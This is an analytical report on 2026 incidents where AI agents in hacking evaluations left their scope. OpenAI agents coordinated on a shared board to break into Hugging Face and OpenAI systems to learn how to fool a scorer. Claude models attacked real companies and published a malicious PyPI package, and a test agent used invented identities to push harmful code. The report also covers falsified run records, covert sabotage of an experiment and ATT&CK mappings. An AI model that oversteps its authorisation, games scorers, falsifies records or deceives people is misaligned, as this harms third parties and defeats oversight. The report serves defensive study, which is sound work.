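| 12 July | A key for the company's private network | A connection to a network with 181 enrolled devices | The key was stored among the secrets and was still valid |

The storage driver needed fairly broad rights on the cluster to attach disks to containers. Those rights included permission to create containers anywhere, even one with access to the whole disk of the machine it ran on. The agents created such a container and took control of the machine without having to find a flaw in the kernel.

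The connector, an internal service that linked Hugging Face's clusters to an access management tool, was worse because several clusters accepted the same account. In a graph of who controls what, its credential was an edge from one cluster's secrets to full control of others. The agents had taken the whole morning and half the afternoon to get from reading a worker's files to running a command on it, and they then used this credential to get into two clusters in a second. noze argues that the credential mattered more than every unknown flaw in the attack. That seems right about the spread, but the agents needed those flaws to get into a worker before they could read the credential.

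OpenAI's account of the clusters is more cautious. It says that an agent read the connector's credential shortly before midnight, listed about 54 clusters and other destinations, and obtained administrator-level read-only access to one cluster. Agents then created a powerful container in a second cluster early on 12 July. OpenAI also confirms that the agents had full control of "at least one" production machine, while Hugging Face found them on eleven. Perhaps OpenAI counts what it can show its agents did, while Hugging Face counts what the credentials allowed. But that does not explain why Hugging Face reports the connector in use at 22:43 and OpenAI only around midnight.

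Both companies say the agents reached more than one cluster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the intruder, described movement into several clusters over a weekend. According to OpenAI, the agents went from their first command on a single worker to administrator or machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents then collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, source code and the company's messaging system. They used the signing key to make a token and downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file with it. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym. OpenAI says they also accessed four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Agents proposed a change to one of these repositories, and this started an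 automated test that ran their code, but nobody merged the change.

Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud provider was a dry run, meaning the provider simulated the command without carrying it out.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators ended early that day. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed the runs. The remaining agents continued more slowly until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

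### How the agents divided the work

OpenAI had given these agents separate tasks and no means of working together. They developed a division of labour within hours.

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself. The new agent had a much larger computing budget left, so PHASEONE10841 sent it its notes and let it continue the research. The new agent became the board's busiest organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents that accepted these assignments often delegated parts to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had worked on something that originated with this organiser.

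Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY assigned agents to "lanes", so that one group might work on taking over machines while another searched for data. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it.

Because agents shared credentials, an agent could take part without breaking into anything itself. One GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Agents in another run opened results that compromised workers had uploaded to a public dataset, without ever contacting the workers. A record of either run alone would show a valid credential or a public download, but not the theft, which happened in a different run.

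Agents could also damage one another's work, so they developed rules. An agent could claim a piece of shared infrastructure as its "owner", post HOLD to make others wait, or VETO a proposal. While preparing to copy a dataset, JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to hold, and others waited for it to post GO. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one of them reasoning that it should "ask permission".

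None of these agents had authority to give permission. They were runs of the same one or two models, on tasks of the same kind, and nobody at OpenAI had put one in charge of another. Yet many treated the board's rules as if they settled what was allowed. One agent obtained credentials for a cloud service, noted that nobody had posted a HOLD, and concluded that the board did not forbid using them outside Hugging Face. Another paused because it recognised that its task did not cover running code on Hugging Face's systems, but a third agent wrote GO and gave it six minutes.

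The rules could also be a formality. One agent announced a risky step and promised to stop if anyone objected, but waited only about 40 seconds for objections. In other cases the rules worked rather well. When one team lost a file from a shared cache, the agent that owned the file did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write there. The teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

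On 13 July an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, at least 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although METR found one agent that acted on a signature without checking it. The signatures made impersonation harder because they could show which agent had sent an order, but that agent still had no right to give it.

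A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the attack. One saw the harmful datasets, decided that another agent was probably behind them and stayed out. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent found email credentials on the Modal machine and asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Going by the name in the first agent's reasoning, the second agent was 38148c, which had also found the Hugging Face tokens and made a worker give up its files.

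Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent observed that the attack was outside its scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that did.

### Answers or clues about the scorer

After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that many of them attacked Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked, so that they could fool it. These agents already had their flags, because they had worked out from public code how ExploitGym generates them. But they believed the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag if the agent had not used the specified flaw. At first, the companies gave a different motive. OpenAI said in July that its models wanted test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and Hugging Face inferred the same from the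 agents' actions.

METR had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want another run's record for either reason, so the exact percentages carry little weight. But METR's general finding is better supported than Hugging Face's, because METR had the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face did not.

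By August, OpenAI's explanation included both motives. OpenAI also said that its own version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

### The route into OpenAI's own cluster

Agents had also been attacking OpenAI's systems. From 9 July, they worked on replacing a target program in the benchmark with a version easier to break into. They exploited another flaw in the registry to store their version under the trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded it.

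On 13 July, agents stored a harmful software package in the Organization 1 account and had the registry fetch and process it. A flaw in how the registry handled such packages let the agents run code on the server. They took the key that the registry used to sign administrator tokens. Anyone with this key could make a valid token at any time, without exploiting another flaw or leaving a program on the server. Agents left the key, encrypted, in a part of the cache that anyone could read, along with what was needed to decrypt it and code for making tokens.

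Six days later, agents from another internal model found all this during a separate evaluation. They had not taken part in the original theft, but they made a new administrator token without needing to repeat it, and the registry accepted the token.

On 19 July, agents noticed that the machine hosting one of the registry's containers ran a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw. They adapted a public exploit for it, escaped the container and took full control of the machine at 15:59. They also used credentials from compromised machines. By then, agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster and created network entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

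According to OpenAI, none of this contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended six days earlier. Some steps depended on flaws, one of them public and unpatched, but the token came from a key that earlier agents had left behind. At 17:34, an agent developed a working exploit for its CyberGym challenge and captured the flag, as OpenAI had asked it to do. Three minutes later, OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs.

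## Other agents that left their scope, and why they did

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from one of its tests and traced them to agents that were trying to deceive people on the internet.

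### Four Claude models on the open internet

Irregular, an AI security company, built all four exercises in which Claude left its scope. In each, Claude got a fictional story and a target machine, and had to retrieve a hidden flag. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic says none of the prompts named the systems in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. In each run, a single agent worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

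| Model | What it reached | How it ended | Movement between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | An outside machine, where it gained administrator rights and read one person's private information | It used up its budget | Yes, out of the exercise and into the machine |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company's web application and several hundred rows of data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the application stopped responding | Little, because it attacked a public website directly |
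| Internal research model | One company's application and files | It recognised a real company and stopped | Yes, by way of machines in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's live database | The session timed out | Yes, with a credential from a machine that had run its code |

Of these agents, Mythos 5 made the greatest effort. In the exercise, it read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. If the agent registered that name and uploaded harmful code, the employee's computer would install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, but the PyPI that the agent could reach was the real one.

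To open a PyPI account, the agent needed an email address, and it looked for a phone number so that it could get one. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy the number. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and published three versions of the package. PyPI took the package down within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its owner's credentials, and the agent used them to get into that company's database. The agent had never heard of the company, so it could hardly have thought the company was part of its task.

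In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the correct target, a fictional company, before finding a real company with almost the same name. It noted that the website was real and attacked it anyway, downloading users' email addresses and chat histories and deleting an account. The company being real was not the reason any of the four runs stopped.

The other two models lost their targets. The exercise automatically shut down the internal research model's target after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 others, decided that the machines it found belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised the company's name. This was probably luck, because when Anthropic replayed the moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

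The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It identified the task as impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

To see how common such behaviour is, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a harmful package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Opus 5, another newer model, in 31%. A fixed test would probably have produced lower rates, because another AI system ran this simulation and actively tried to provoke misconduct. The models also acted harmfully only when they had written that something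 about the situation was fake, and in this test they were right. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than any of the individual percentages.

### Nineteen actions in the UK's tests

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately gave their agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, because they wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker. They ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of these, agents took 19 actions outside their scope against real people and organisations.

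Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Anthropic found no such attempt to hide evidence in its own four cases. The agent also sent people files and messages to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

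The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no harm in the outside world, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. These were attempts to gain a foothold in other people's systems, and would have become lateral movement only if they had worked. But AISI says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, because preventing it depended on an alert person and not on a technical barrier.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub telling other agents with the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had done much the same with a package registry inside the company, which suggests that any website where an agent can post may serve as shared storage between runs.

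### Overreach in ordinary work

The first notes on OpenAI's registry came from agents whose tasks involved no hacking. They were missing a file for a spreadsheet or a protein problem. OpenAI has since found other cases in its training records. One agent had to publish a post with a specified edit time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set it. The agent searched its surroundings and found that its browser ran with full administrator rights. It used the browser to give itself the same rights, a case of privilege escalation on a single machine, and then changed the time.

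Another agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, then gained access to the original and copied it. This agent did use one system to get into another, and it received a high reward for the result.

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes experiments from March 2026 in a simulated company network. While doing routine jobs such as researching documents and maintaining backups, the agents found vulnerabilities, gained extra rights, disabled security tools and sent data out. Gaining rights and leaking data can happen on a single machine, so these actions alone do not amount to lateral movement.

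Irregular emphasises that nobody asked the agents to attack anything, but the news article *AI Agents Leaked Passwords and Disabled Antivirus Without Being Asked To* reports that they had instructions to "creatively work around any obstacles". Those instructions make the results less surprising, since some of the obstacles were security controls. The results are still relevant because people do write such prompts, and few of them mean to let the agent switch off antivirus software.

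Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. They simulated jobs in software engineering, data work and server administration that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 is older and less capable, so skill at hacking does not explain the differences between the models.

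Some agents leave their scope to work against their task. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI laboratory in which the agent had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret, for instance by replacing the experiment's approved input with zeros. Several other models also interfered but almost always disclosed it. These agents fall outside the definition of overreach used here because they were not trying too hard to finish their task. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they warn against ranking models by the results.

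### Impossible tasks and long runs

The agents in most of these cases were stuck. On ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

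(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may just be very hard, but ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. METR also found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat through the registry had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

Overreach was also more common with longer reasoning. OpenAI had given its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than customers can buy, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because an agent that solves its task early has no reason to use a large budget. The two probably work together, since an agent with a hard task runs out of permitted approaches and a long run gives it time to try ones that aren't permitted.

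Anthropic has the better evidence that the lack of an exit matters, because it changed only that condition. It replayed the internal research model's run with a new instruction that let the model end the task without penalty, using a command and a valid justification, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. The model always gave up within four turns in replays that started around the point where its target disappeared, but it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time in replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. An exit seems to work best before the agent has reasoned its way to a different plan.

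Some of AISI's prompts had a mistake that made the agent think no solution existed within its scope. But agents also left their scope in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so believing the task was impossible doesn't fully explain why they left.

### Biased reading of the evidence

In July, Anthropic largely took its models' written reasoning at face value. Because the models had kept calling the internet a simulation, the company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model as an agent). Anthropic also noted, with some caution, that its newest model had behaved best.

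By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

In one experiment behind this change, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system, while the agent had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the agent's prompt said it had no internet access and the copies did not have that context. But the agent had also tried to buy a phone number, which a simulation would be unlikely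 to require.

In a second experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from just before the agent committed to uploading the harmful package, and added signs that the network was real. With the signs, the agent wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without them. Only telling the agent outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the agent looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

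Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission. Its behaviour did not change when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the agent touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was only reading. An explicit note from the operator cut the share to zero. When asked who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had no permission.

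OpenAI's agents often had no such misunderstanding. METR found that they realised the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Agents called recruiters looked for others with little budget left and persuaded some to risk their own tasks on experiments, such as crashing their own target to see whether the registry would supply an easier one. An agent that gives up its own chance of success is a borderline case of overreach, although the trick it was helping to find would have worked on tasks like its own.

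Better recognition of scope would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but less with agents that already knew where the limits were.

### Training that rewarded probing

During training, a model receives a reward when it completes a task, which makes whatever it did more likely in future, even if that included breaking into something. The agent that copied the hidden library and the one that changed the time of its post both received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack and found that this sort of probing had become more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

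A rise during training is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the model was also becoming more capable. Anthropic tested the idea more directly with a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, which included a task that could not be completed honestly and flaws that were easy to exploit. None of its eight public models attacked the simulated Hugging Face in any run. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This version had learned to cheat on its training tasks, and the cheating carried over to breaking into systems.

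The origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning is less clear. Anthropic found milder forms of it in about 2% to 4% of training episodes for several models, most commonly an argument that the tests would not check for a violation. But the rate did not rise during training, so the company doubts that it directly rewarded the habit. In about 0.025% of its episodes, Mythos 5 also excused reckless acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. It was correct that the websites were simulated, as training websites usually are. A model trained almost entirely on simulated systems may assume that the next unfamiliar system is simulated too.

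Anthropic did find a mistake of its own. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without them, partly because it suspected these tasks made the model lazy and partly because employees found the released version more usable. Later it continued training a half-trained copy of the model with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy's average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model scored 4.1. Anthropic now thinks leaving these tasks out probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour.

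### Missing instructions

Companies usually sell a model together with standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and a harness that restricts what it does. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the prompt and harness its customers get. It later found that using ChatGPT's production harness and prompt could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during these tasks by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so the figure does not show how much of the reduction came from the prompt alone.

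To test the effect of a reminder, Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a statement that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but when three turns of its own work followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

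Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the original run, so a limit that fades after three actions would have covered very little of it. OpenAI's result is more encouraging, perhaps because the prompt was there from the start instead of arriving after the agent had left its scope. An operator can repeat a reminder, but someone first has to write down the scope, and neither Anthropic's four prompts nor AISI's instructions did so clearly enough to rule out what the agents did.

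### Were these only misconfigured hacking tests?

A sceptic could say that these incidents happened because companies told models to hack, removed their safeguards and set up the tests badly. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that AISI's tests took place "under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", and Axios also reports that it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run. Anthropic considers such incidents unlikely when nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

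The objection is right about the most serious cases. Every break-in at an outside organisation described here happened during a hacking test, in which the agent was assigned to attack a computer and its only error was attacking the wrong one. An agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet would have to depart much further from its task to do the same.

Misconfiguration only partly explains why the agents left their scope. It explains how Claude got onto the internet, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had opened the connection deliberately, and Mythos 5 overreached in that case too. A configuration mistake also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 went looking for cryptocurrency. Ordinary company networks have many forgotten permissions and open paths, as CISA's testers keep finding, so a model that behaves well only in a correctly configured environment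 would cause trouble in many offices.

OpenAI's spreadsheet and protein tasks are the most direct answer to the objection, because the agents had no hacking assignment and still tried to get round the network's limits. As in the hacking tests, their task was blocked. This also happens often in everyday work, where files go missing and servers go down. Most agents that run into this will presumably report the problem or give up, and Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its tests arise once a model is in use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception, but a list of known cases cannot show how many runs went well. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

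## How well attack frameworks describe an overreaching agent

Security companies described the July intrusion with the frameworks they use for human attackers, and most of the intrusion fits them. Elastic, which sells security software, published a list of the ATT&CK techniques it recognised in public accounts of the break-in at Hugging Face. The list covers the incident as a whole, so matching techniques to steps takes some judgement. In the table, "Yes" means the technique is on Elastic's list, and "No" means the match is only an inference from ATT&CK's definitions and the companies' accounts.

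| What the agents did | Tactic | Technique | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left notes on the registry | No good match | Nearest is Web Service (T1102) | No |
| Gained administrator rights on the registry | Privilege Escalation | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068) | No |
| Relayed requests through the registry | Command and Control | Proxy (T1090) | No |
| Found users' tokens in a public dataset | Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Yes |
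| Used a harmful dataset to read a worker's files | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Yes |
| Ran commands on workers | Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Yes |
| Controlled workers through a public dataset | Command and Control | Application Layer Protocol (T1071) | Yes |
| Took over the machine under a worker | Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host (T1611) | No |
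| Listed the clusters within reach | Discovery | Container and Resource Discovery (T1613) | Yes |
| Entered other clusters with a connector's credential | Lateral Movement | Remote Services (T1021) | Yes |
| Made tokens with a stolen signing key | Credential Access | Forge Web Credentials (T1606) | No |

Attack frameworks describe the events at Hugging Face well. Deepwatch, another security company, published its own mapping of those events. Both companies also classify the harmful dataset as a supply chain compromise under ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

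The notes on the registry are a poor match for Web Service, which covers intruders who use a legitimate site to pass orders to machines they have taken over. The agents that wrote the first notes had not taken over anything, so a defender who files these notes under command and control will look for a compromised machine and not find one. This gap is serious because the agents would have been much easier to stop in May than in July.

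Even a complete list of techniques can miss what makes an operation dangerous. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. All 13,873 of their observations fitted ATT&CK. The highest-risk actor, which ran an espionage campaign in 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude chain the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. When Guru and colleagues wrote in June, ATT&CK had no entries for this kind of autonomous coordination, and they were discussing the problem with MITRE. ATT&CK's October release added techniques involving AI, which may have narrowed the gap.

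### Agents without an attacker in MITRE's catalogues

ATLAS mostly treats AI systems as targets, which limits how well it describes overreaching agents. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, describes it as a guide to how attackers exploit AI, with 170 techniques and 57 case studies. Zenity, a company that helped write the entries on agents, reports 14 new techniques and sub-techniques, drawn from a collection of attacks that adversaries can use against agents.

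ATLAS also has an Escape to Host entry, which corresponds to the ATT&CK technique in the table. PromptRiskDB's copy of the catalogue describes an adversary escaping from a sandbox through an AI system, for instance by changing an agent's configuration so that it no longer asks for confirmation. OpenAI's agents also escaped from sandboxes, but nobody was using them to do it. A defender can still apply the entry by reading "adversary" as whatever carried out the action.

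ATLAS appears to have no case study of the July incident, though one could be added soon because MITRE (2026) now updates ATLAS every month. In October, MITRE added the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to ATT&CK, but that case differs because AI was helping an attacker.

Without a category for such agents, companies have classified them as attackers. Deepwatch lists the "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as an intrusion set, a term for activity that analysts attribute to one actor. Elastic uses a model that links each adversary to a victim, and names OpenAI's models as the adversary and Hugging Face as the victim. Elastic lists OpenAI as a second victim because the agents had broken into OpenAI's systems first.

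These labels are adequate for organising evidence but less useful for predicting behaviour. Analysts profile human groups because their habits tend to last, but an agent's habits can change with its next version or its instructions. OpenAI found that a different prompt and harness sharply reduced break-ins on the same test.

### Testing the kill chain's assumptions

In the kill chain, an intruder starts outside the network and has to deliver something harmful to get in. OpenAI's agents started inside, with a command line, a package installer and a credential that the company had given them, so there was no delivery for defences such as email filters to block.

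At Hugging Face, the agents did start outside, and uploading the harmful dataset was the delivery stage. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face describes what followed as a "standard escalation shape", in which the agent surveyed its surroundings, installed a small program, set up a control channel and moved on. The kill chain therefore describes the incident fairly well from Hugging Face's point of view and poorly from OpenAI's. An organisation that runs agents may need to plan for being in either position.

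Attack frameworks also assume that the intruder has an objective and works toward it. These agents' objective changed from exploiting particular programs to fooling a scorer, which METR believes led many of them to Hugging Face. Their interest in Hugging Face fell when the stolen material turned out to be little help in fooling the scorer, though many runs had also ended by then. Human intruders improvise too, but they usually have some idea of what would be worth stealing. A defender who inferred these agents' target from their first few days of activity would probably have protected the wrong systems.

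The kill chain's most useful claim is that blocking any one stage defeats the attack. This holds for a single route, but hundreds of agents can try many routes at once. If each of *k* independent routes has a probability *p* of working, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If there are 50 independent routes and each has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 92%, so defences that stop 19 out of 20 attempts would usually fail.

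The agents changed routes when something blocked them. According to Elastic, they tried early on to reach the cloud provider's metadata service through a dataset. Hugging Face's list of allowed web addresses stopped those attempts, and the agents then turned to files on the worker itself.

Real routes are rarely independent, though, which helps the defender. Many of the agents' routes out of OpenAI's network depended on the package registry. Blocking one kind of request left them with others, but OpenAI eventually removed the registry, which closed every route that ran through it. The kill chain's advice still works if defenders apply it to something that many routes share. In the graph of who controls what, defenders need to find a cut, a set of nodes or links whose removal separates the attacker from the target, and blocking a single path rarely does this.

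The installation stage assumes that an intruder needs to leave something running to return. Some agents did this, but it was not always necessary. Extracts from Hugging Face's timeline on the link site skybrian describe agents rebuilding their tools each time a short-lived environment started from scratch. OpenAI notes that the signing key left in the registry's cache meant later agents did not need a lasting implant. A clean-up that only looks for unfamiliar programs would miss a key in a shared store, and the key keeps working until someone replaces it.

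Command and control is also partly unnecessary for agents. A compromised worker at Hugging Face needed a channel to receive orders, but the agents giving those orders had no human operator to contact. Cutting off the message board would have made the agents less effective, but it would not have stopped those that could work alone, as the two that broke out of their sandboxes on 9 July did.

### Intruders and overreaching agents compared

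The table compares a careful human intruder with the agents in the known cases. The differences are tendencies, since some intruders are noisy and some agents give up.

| | Human intruder | Overreaching agent | What this predicts for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | To steal, spy or cause damage | To finish a task | Alerts for ransomware or sabotage may stay silent, but the task can explain what the agent is looking for |
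| Stealth | Hides from defenders | Often ignores defenders, but may try to fool a scorer | Network records show a lot, while records within the agent's reach may be false |
| Speed | Often days or weeks between important steps | Often minutes or seconds | Bursts of activity stand out, but people have little time to respond |
| Failed attempts | Keeps them few | Makes thousands | Refused requests are plentiful, and the successful ones are hard to find among them |
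| Valid credentials | Steals or guesses them | Has some from the start and finds more | The first use looks normal, so a change of credential is a better sign |
| Response to a refusal | Waits or looks for another way in | Usually tries another way at once, but may stop if told clearly | A refusal followed by a new route to the same place is suspicious |

An agent's intentions are easiest to infer from what it leaves alone. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. An alarm for bulk theft of customer data would have had little to detect, even though the agents were copying many of the company's own credentials.

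The evidence on stealth is mixed. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were interested in altering the records of their own runs, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators, but a false record misleads a person just as well. OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors see. However, METR found at least 96 altered transcripts among those OpenAI had given it, so anyone using such records should check them against others that agents cannot reach. Defenders also cannot count on agents being indifferent to detection, since an agent in the UK's tests edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

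The difference in speed is clearer. The actions that Hugging Face recovered average about 160 an hour over four and a half days. The activity spread from one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours, whereas CISA's testers, who were trying to stay unnoticed, took about two weeks to reach a domain controller.

In July, failures helped hide the agents, although they should also make such agents easy to notice. Hugging Face's staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from different systems, and the successful path was hidden among failed ones. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly describes the early probes as each too minor to escalate on its own.

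Speed and failures show that software is at work, but a criminal's agent would show both too. Elastic lists other signs of an agent, such as repeating a command that has already succeeded or following a skilled exploit with a malformed command. It recommends using them as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) correctly attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system five days before OpenAI revealed that the models were its own. The most direct clue to the motive was the benchmark names in the agents' searches, and an agent on an ordinary office task would not leave that clue.

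How an agent reacts to a refusal may be the most useful test of an attack framework, because agents respond differently to technical barriers and to instructions. When OpenAI's network rules blocked a connection, an agent went through the registry instead. But in Anthropic's replays, an explicit note from the operator kept Claude Opus 4.7 away from a real company's website every time. A human intruder would have ignored the note. Some agents would too, particularly those that already know they are out of scope, so operators still need technical barriers.

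### Does intent matter?

One view is that defenders should concentrate on techniques. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques in the July incident mundane and says the novelty was the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model". It recommends isolating systems that run code, limiting what credentials can do and watching the accounts that software uses, all of which work even if defenders don't know what an agent is trying to achieve.

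Hugging Face's experience supports this view. The company cut off the agents' access before it knew who was running them or why. Waiting to establish intent would have given the agents more time. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* reports that the company's repairs focused on narrower credentials, stronger isolation and tighter access controls, which would hinder a criminal just as much.

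Security teams traditionally score risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the score is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a self-spreading exploit with an AI tool. The user has no harmful intent, so the score is zero even though the exploit is dangerous. They therefore add their factors instead. An overreaching agent would also score zero if the factors were multiplied.

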